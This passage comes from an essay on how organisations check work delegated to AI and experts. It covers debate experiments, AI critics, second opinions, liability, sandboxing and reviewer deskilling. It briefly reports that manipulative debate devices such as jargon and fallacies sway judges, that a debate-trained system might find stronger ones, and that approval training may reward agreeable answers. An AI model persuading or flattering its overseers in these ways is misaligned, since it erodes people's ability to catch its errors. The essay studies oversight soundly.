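| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs but the single adviser did not, which is a reason to be wary of asking an AI system to explain and defend its own answer. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, so an organisation with several judges should probably just count their votes.

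Judgments made after a debate are still unreliable. The published percentages suggest that about 92 people judged a debate alone, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Even the weighted votes were wrong more than a third of the time. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a panel that is right 65.3% of the time judges each one after a debate. If the panel is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it rejects 65 of the wrong answers and 312 of the right ones. A company that followed the panel's verdicts would make 347 mistakes, compared with 100 if it accepted every answer unread.

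People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An organisation could send the less confident verdicts to an expert, though about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

Presentation also affects the verdict. Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used devices such as jargon, extra length or fallacies. These moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average effect of such devices may be smaller, but a system trained to win debates might find more effective ones.

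Companies could use AI judges instead of people, but the results for judges weaker than the debaters are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed the case, those in the minority often gave in, and more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

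In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps an AI judge, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three pairs. In those, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. With only five pairs, this is a promising hypothesis rather than a rule, but human reviewers could ask whether their own critics recognise wrong answers better than they do, and whether they still check what the critics say.

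### An independent second expert

The manager could also pay another mathematician to examine the proof. Unlike her own approval, the second expert's verdict would be new evidence, as long as the expert reaches it independently and has no stake in the result. The manager should therefore choose the expert herself, pay a fee that does not depend on the verdict, and hold back any earlier reviews until the expert has reached a conclusion.

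A second opinion is worth paying for when a mistake would cost enough. In the earlier car repair example, a minor repair cost the customer €50 and a major one €120. Suppose a garage recommends the major repair, and a mechanic who does no repairs offers to inspect the car for €20. If the fault is minor, the customer saves €70 on the repair. Assuming the mechanic judges correctly, the inspection saves money on average if the chance that the major repair is unnecessary is more than about 29% (20/70). A rival garage might inspect the car for free, but it would have a reason to criticise the first garage in order to win the job.

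Experts with similar training may overlook the same errors. If two experts each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But suppose neither has learned to recognise a kind of error that makes up 20% of the total. If each still misses 30% overall, each misses one in eight of the remaining errors, and together they miss about 21%. A third expert with the same background would hardly help, whereas someone from a different specialism might. The same reasoning applies to buying a second AI model, particularly if it comes from the same company or was trained on much the same material.

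Reviewers who are both knowledgeable and disinterested can be hard to find. Axiom plans to publish its list of errors in consultation with group theorists whose work the classification relies on. They are probably the best people to ask, but they have a stake in how the original proof looks.

The expert also needs the means to check the work. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to check the 13 million lines. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw the check succeed, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A less careful expert might have praised the project without that check, so an organisation that hires an expert should ask what they were unable to examine as well as what they concluded.

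If the two experts disagree, the manager is in the position of Goldman's novice. She can ask them to agree on a specific point that would settle the matter, consult a third expert, or treat the disagreement as a reason to wait.

### Results, track records and liability

A reviewer who cannot judge the work can sometimes judge its outcome instead. For example, a company that cannot assess a forecasting method can compare last year's forecasts with what happened. It needs the complete record, including failed forecasts, and should get it from someone other than the forecaster.

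A track record can reveal frequent failures, but it is weak evidence against rare ones. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A supplier with 300 clean cases might therefore still fail once in 100, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean cases. The record also has to cover the same kind of work by the same delegate. If a company replaces the AI model behind its service, customers should not assume that the old record still applies.

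Liability uses results differently, by making the supplier pay for harm. This gives the supplier a reason to look for errors, which makes sense because it can usually find them more cheaply than the customer can. If skipping a safety check saves a supplier €100,000 but creates a 5% chance of €10 million in damage, full liability adds an expected cost of €500,000, so the supplier loses by skipping the check. But if the supplier has only €1 million to lose, the expected cost falls to €50,000 and the supplier gains by skipping it. The expected cost is also €50,000 if the supplier could pay in full but victims can trace the damage to it only one time in ten. Compulsory insurance could help when the supplier has too little to lose, since an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the supplier's work.

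Both methods fail when harm appears too late or cannot be undone. If a lending system approves 500 loans a day and bad loans take two years to default, it will have approved 365,000 before the first clear results. By then, the people responsible may have left, or the supplier may have closed. After an aircraft crash, liability can compensate the families and encourage care in future designs, but it cannot bring back the dead. In such cases, somebody has to assess the work before anyone relies on it.

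### Limits on the delegate, or no delegate

Before running Anthropic's 13 million lines of code, Buzzard put them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. He could do this without understanding the code, as long as he knew what the sandbox would let it reach.

Limits like this are useful when reviewers cannot estimate how likely the delegate is to fail. If a purchasing agent can spend at most €5,000 a month, the company knows the most it can lose directly, however bad the agent's judgement is. The limit has to apply to the total. An agent with a cap of €500 per order and no cap on the number of orders can still spend €100,000 by placing 200 of them. A system that is only allowed to send messages cannot move money itself, but it might persuade someone else to. Reviewers therefore need to understand what the permissions allow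 together, which can be difficult in a large organisation.

The limit may instead apply to how the delegate works. Bainbridge, for example, proposed control computers that operators can follow. Likewise, a company could accept a simpler product whose safety its own engineers can assess. The research manager might redesign her product so that it still works if the theorem is false, or test it with a few customers who can easily switch back.

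If no check is good enough and no limit makes a mistake tolerable, the remaining choice is not to delegate the work. That decision can be revisited, since better tools or a suitable expert may become available. But the manager should compare delegation with the alternatives. Her own staff might make more mistakes than the AI, and doing without the product also has drawbacks. A ban can also fail if people find the tool useful and keep using it secretly, and the organisation then loses what little oversight it had.

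The manager can also combine the remedies, for example by commissioning a formal proof, paying an independent mathematician to check the statement, and releasing the product to a few customers first. A combination gives more protection when the remedies have different weaknesses.

| Remedy | What the reviewer must still be able to judge, or find someone to judge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter | The work fails on a case that nobody tested |
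| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement and its assumptions match what was meant | The machine verifies the wrong claim |
| Dividing the work | Each part, and whether the parts fit together | An error hides in a missing condition or an outside assumption |
| An AI critic | Whether a specific objection is right | The critic misses the error, or the reviewer believes a bad objection |
| Debate | Which side is right on the point in dispute | The more persuasive side wins, or the dispute never reaches a point the judge can settle |
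| A second expert | Whether the expert is competent, independent and able to see the work | Both experts share a blind spot, or they disagree |
| Track record and liability | Whether the outcome was good and who caused it | Failures are too rare to show up, harm arrives too late, or the supplier cannot pay |
| Limits on the delegate | What the delegate can do with all its permissions combined | Small permitted actions add up to a large loss |
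| Not delegating | How well the work would go without the delegate | The alternative is worse, or people delegate in secret |

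## Remedies that do not fit, and how one failure becomes the other

An organisation that misdiagnoses a failing check can spend a lot on a remedy that hardly helps. In the earlier worked cases, both teams catch 14% of seeded errors at work, but at their best Team A catches 80% and Team B only 18%. Suppose shorter queues and better pay would bring either team up to its best rate. Suppose also that training would raise Team A's best rate to 95% and Team B's to 80%, but that each team would still achieve the same fraction of its best rate at work as before.

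| | Team A (mostly tedium) | Team B (mostly incomprehension) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate now | 14% | 14% |
| After shorter queues and better pay | 80% | 18% |
| After training | 17% | 62% |

The second row follows from the definition of a ceiling. The last row depends on the assumption that training leaves attention unchanged, which may be wrong. People who understand more of the work may also check it more carefully, because they find errors more often when they look.

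### Paying someone who cannot find the errors

In the payment scheme described earlier, a bonus for correcting seeded errors led reviewers to make an effort of 0.5 and catch half the errors. Yin and colleagues assume in their proof that full effort catches every error. They do not consider a reviewer who misses some errors even at full effort, but a few lines are enough to extend their model to that case.

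Suppose full effort catches only a share *k* of errors, so that *q(e)* = *ke*. The employer still seeds 5% of items and pays 10 for each seed the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's expected gain per item is now

0.5*ke* − *e*²/2.

Each extra unit of effort adds 0.5*k* to expected pay and *e* to the cost, so the reviewer stops at *e* = 0.5*k*. The detection rate is *k* times this effort, or 0.5*k*².

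| Share of errors the reviewer could find (*k*) | Effort | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 2% |

A reviewer who is less able to judge the work recognises fewer errors and also looks less, because looking rarely finds any. Together, these effects cut detection here from 50% to 2% when ability drops fivefold.

A supervisor watching the reviewer in the last row would see a tenth of the possible effort and might well conclude that the problem was boredom. Raising the bonus fivefold would bring effort back to 0.5, but detection would reach only 10%. Training that raised *k* to 0.8 would bring detection to 32% with the original bonus.

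The model assumes that reviewers know how able they are. Someone with a *k* of 0.2 who believes it is 1 would still make an effort of 0.5 and catch 10% of errors. Such overconfidence may be common, given how confident programmers were about code with hidden defects. Seeds that are too easy have a similar effect. A reviewer who could find every seed but only a fifth of the real errors would catch half the seeds and 10% of the real errors. The seeds would keep them working, but their score on the seeds would hide how little they understood. The model also leaves out conscience, even though the research manager read every line of her proof without a bonus.

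### When an explanation makes checking easier

Experiments on AI explanations offer some evidence of what happens when an aid, rather than a payment, changes whether checking is worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

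The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. The researchers recorded overreliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. The figures below are coefficients from their statistical models, not percentage points. A larger number means a bigger reduction in overreliance, and an interval that includes zero means no clear effect.

| Change | Maze size | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
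|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Adding a highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Adding a highlighted route | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighting the route instead of writing it in words | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Adding a highlighted route, in the study that varied pay | Large | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

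Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A highlighted route saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve without it. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but tracing a highlighted route across it is fairly quick. In a small exploratory test where the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

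The study that varied pay comes closest to comparing the two kinds of remedy, because half of its 114 participants also saw the route. Showing the route seems to have helped more than raising the bonus fiftyfold did. But anyone could solve even the largest maze with enough effort, so *k* was close to 1 throughout. The experiment therefore compared two remedies for tedium failures, paying people more to check and making checking easier.

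A different kind of difficulty produced the opposite pattern. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The highlights reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder. On the hardest decisions, they may have increased it.

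Explanations therefore helped with hard mazes and easy biographies. These results are compatible because "hard" meant different things in the two tasks. A large maze takes longer to solve but has one answer that anyone can find. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon takes no longer to read than any other, and rereading it may not settle which one it describes. In the payment model, a larger maze makes effort more costly, while a more ambiguous biography lowers *k*.

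The comparison is imperfect for two reasons. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI, so a biography that nearly everyone got wrong in the same way counted as easy. The explanations also differed, because people can check a route through a maze, whereas highlighted words only show what influenced the AI.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this difference between explanations is what matters. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. They classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation did this, and by whether people working with the AI did better than either alone:

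| Did the explanation help people verify the answer? | Tasks | People with AI did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations helped people verify answers, presumably knowing the results.

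They also point out that a small change in the question can make a useful explanation useless. A highlighted route proves that a maze has a way out, but not that the route is the shortest. To check that, the person would need to see the alternatives. An invalid route does not prove that the maze has no way out, so someone who rejects it may still have to solve the maze. Even a good explanation helps only a person who knows what a valid answer looks like, and the research manager does not know that for her proof.

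Aids can also make people faster without making them more accurate. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. People finished sooner, but the explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the machine, and sometimes increased them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with an AI agent that uses a web browser. Reviewers missed small but important errors in the agent's long activity log, so the researchers built a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, reviewers found errors faster with the display (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that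 the agent was right (0.85). People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that a review tool bought to save time may remove much of the tedium while the errors remain. The result also fits what Dissanayake and colleagues saw in programmers, who kept running tests and inspecting output without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect.

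### A bonus for independent judgement

Pay can change how people work without improving the result. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a simple model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. Let *P*_AI and *P*_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* the cost of the person's effort, and *γ* + *β* the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

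*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

If effort costs 1 and the stakes are 10, people will defer to an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. A bonus for correct independent answers removes this distortion if it equals *λ*/*P*_H, where *λ* is the cost of effort and *P*_H is the person's chance of being right. That is 1.25 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 5 for someone who is right 20% of the time, so the organisation would have to offer the larger bonus to the person who is usually wrong.

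The researchers then gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence on the screen. One group earned a bonus for every image they classified correctly on their own. Another earned a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
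|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses strongly affected whether people tried, but overall accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues call these accuracy differences statistically significant, which is doubtful. They report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that would normally give a *t* statistic of about 0.5, far below the usual threshold of 2, but they report 5.04. Their method of weighting participants may have inflated the statistic. By the same calculation, chance could explain even the gain of about seven points on images where people usually beat the AI, but the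 drop in reliance is much too large to be due to chance.

Some participants learned to collect the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to classify the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Self-classifications that matched the AI's answer were most common when every image carried a bonus (45%, against 17% with no bonus). Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but several participants openly described the trick. An organisation that counted independent judgements would have recorded a large improvement, even though some of those judgements were copied from the AI.

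None of these experiments tests both kinds of remedy on both failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied pay and an aid, but only on mazes that people could solve. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues varied how hard it was to decide but offered everyone the same small bonus. Holstein and colleagues included images that people find hard, but tested no aid that would help them recognise the answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes more broadly that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

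A fairly simple experiment, not yet run, could test whether each failure needs its own remedy. Researchers could plant some errors that reviewers can recognise and some that they can't, then randomly assign reviewers to receive a bonus, an aid that supplies the missing knowledge, both or neither. If each failure does need its own remedy, the bonus should mainly help with the recognisable errors and the aid with the others. The payment model predicts that the two together would help more than the sum of their separate effects. For now, the case for matching the remedy to the failure rests on reasoning and on experiments that each test part of it.

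### When practice stops

A tedium failure can turn into an incomprehension failure. Reviewers who stop examining the work get less practice and may eventually lose the ability to find its errors. In the payment example, if the reviewer's ability *k* falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, effort falls from 0.45 to 0.30 and detection falls by more than half, from about 41% to 18%. The reduced effort then gives the reviewer even less practice.

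The change is easy to miss. A team could go on catching 14% of errors at work while its ceiling fell from 80% to 40%. The organisation would find out only when it tried to fix the tedium and got about two-fifths of the improvement it expected.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of the unassisted procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and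 22.4% after it (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, and busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. The patients examined without AI may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since AI normally raises detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed.

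Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of procedures to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to the AI's help may become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a tedium failure. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, the researchers would have needed a ceiling test, such as asking the same doctors to search recorded procedures when rested and rewarded for accuracy.

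### When the skill never forms

People who start a job with AI may never acquire the skill, which was also a worry about the control rooms of Bainbridge's day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They completed short coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

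Programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The sample was small, so the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most here because a reviewer's job is to find faults. People who coded by hand ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong.

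How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who handed over the whole task tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain concepts or asked questions about the code it had written did much better. But each group had only a few members, and the researchers did not assign people to these approaches, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.

Because the researchers assigned access to AI at random, this study is better evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study. But it covers only about an hour of learning, with a quiz right after. Programmers who use a library for months may catch up, and some knowledge may stop being useful if AI always handles it. The participants used a chat assistant, so the study doesn't show what happens to people who supervise an agent that does nearly everything. Such supervisors would presumably get even less practice,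 though they might see far more finished code.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer someone oversees an agent, the less fit they become to do it. Reliable oversight takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Extended use of automation weakens all three, because people less often gather evidence, question a result or solve the problem themselves.

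Most of the cited research is about people who use AI rather than people whose main job is to oversee it. One study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people while they wrote essays with a language model, but it did not show that they became worse at finding errors. The argument is plausible, but there is still no direct evidence that using AI makes people lose the ability to oversee it.

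One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow across many steps. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. However, people can adapt when they learn what they missed. The programmers in the coding-agent experiment, for example, did much better after seeing their first results. In ordinary work, reviewers rarely get such feedback unless someone plants errors for them to find.

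Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need judgement to use an explanation, and that no display can relieve exhaustion or give a reviewer the right background. The maze experiments support the objection up to a point, since a well-designed display eliminated overreliance in a small group after a short practice session. But everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, and few errors in contracts or software are so easy to recognise.

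The last objection is that AI will become so well aligned with what people want that it no longer needs vigilant oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They add that training on users' approval may reward fluent, agreeable answers rather than alignment.

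A weaker version of this objection is harder to dismiss. The AI does not have to be perfect, as long as it improves faster than its reviewers decline. Suppose it processes 10,000 items:

| | AI's error rate | Reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Later | 0.1% | 10% | 9 |

The reviewer has become much worse, but the organisation is far better off. The decline hardly matters if the nine remaining errors are ordinary mistakes, but it matters a great deal if they include the rare disaster that the reviewer was there to prevent. An organisation should therefore decide which errors it still needs people to catch before it spends money on preserving reviewers' skill.

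### Practising without the machine

To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The paper does not test these proposals.

Other evidence for unaided practice is indirect. The coding trial suggests that beginners learn more if they do at least some of the work themselves. The colonoscopy study is less encouraging for experts. After the AI arrived, the centres still did 648 of their 1,382 procedures without it. The doctors as a group therefore had plenty of unaided practice, yet their detection rate fell. Either this much practice did not protect their skill, or the fall had another cause.

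Rotating a reviewer from one queue of AI output to another does little for boredom and gives them no practice at doing the work themselves. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work could help with both.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the organisation could respond with a break, a rotation or retraining. These remedies suit different failures, and a single miss does not show which failure occurred. The organisation could first test the reviewer on similar errors after a rest. If the reviewer catches them, a break or rotation makes sense; if not, the reviewer probably needs retraining.

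Withholding the AI's output on a random sample of items is a simple way to combine practice with measurement. The reviewer does these items without help, then compares the results with the AI's. Suppose a review takes four minutes and doing the item from scratch takes 20. Withholding the output on 5 of every 100 items raises the total time by 20%, from 400 to 480 minutes. That is a lot of extra time for routine work, but it may be worthwhile where a missed error could kill someone.

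The organisation also needs a large sample to spot a gradual decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in the colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided items in each period. A small team could pool several months of results, or use difficult test items on which a loss of skill would show up sooner.

Practising without the machine preserves people's ability to do the work their own way. It would not have helped the biologist whose machine filled gaps in her data with a statistical method she had never learned, because cleaning spreadsheets by hand would not have taught her that method. When a machine uses a method its reviewers have never used, they need to learn it, or the organisation needs someone who already understands it.
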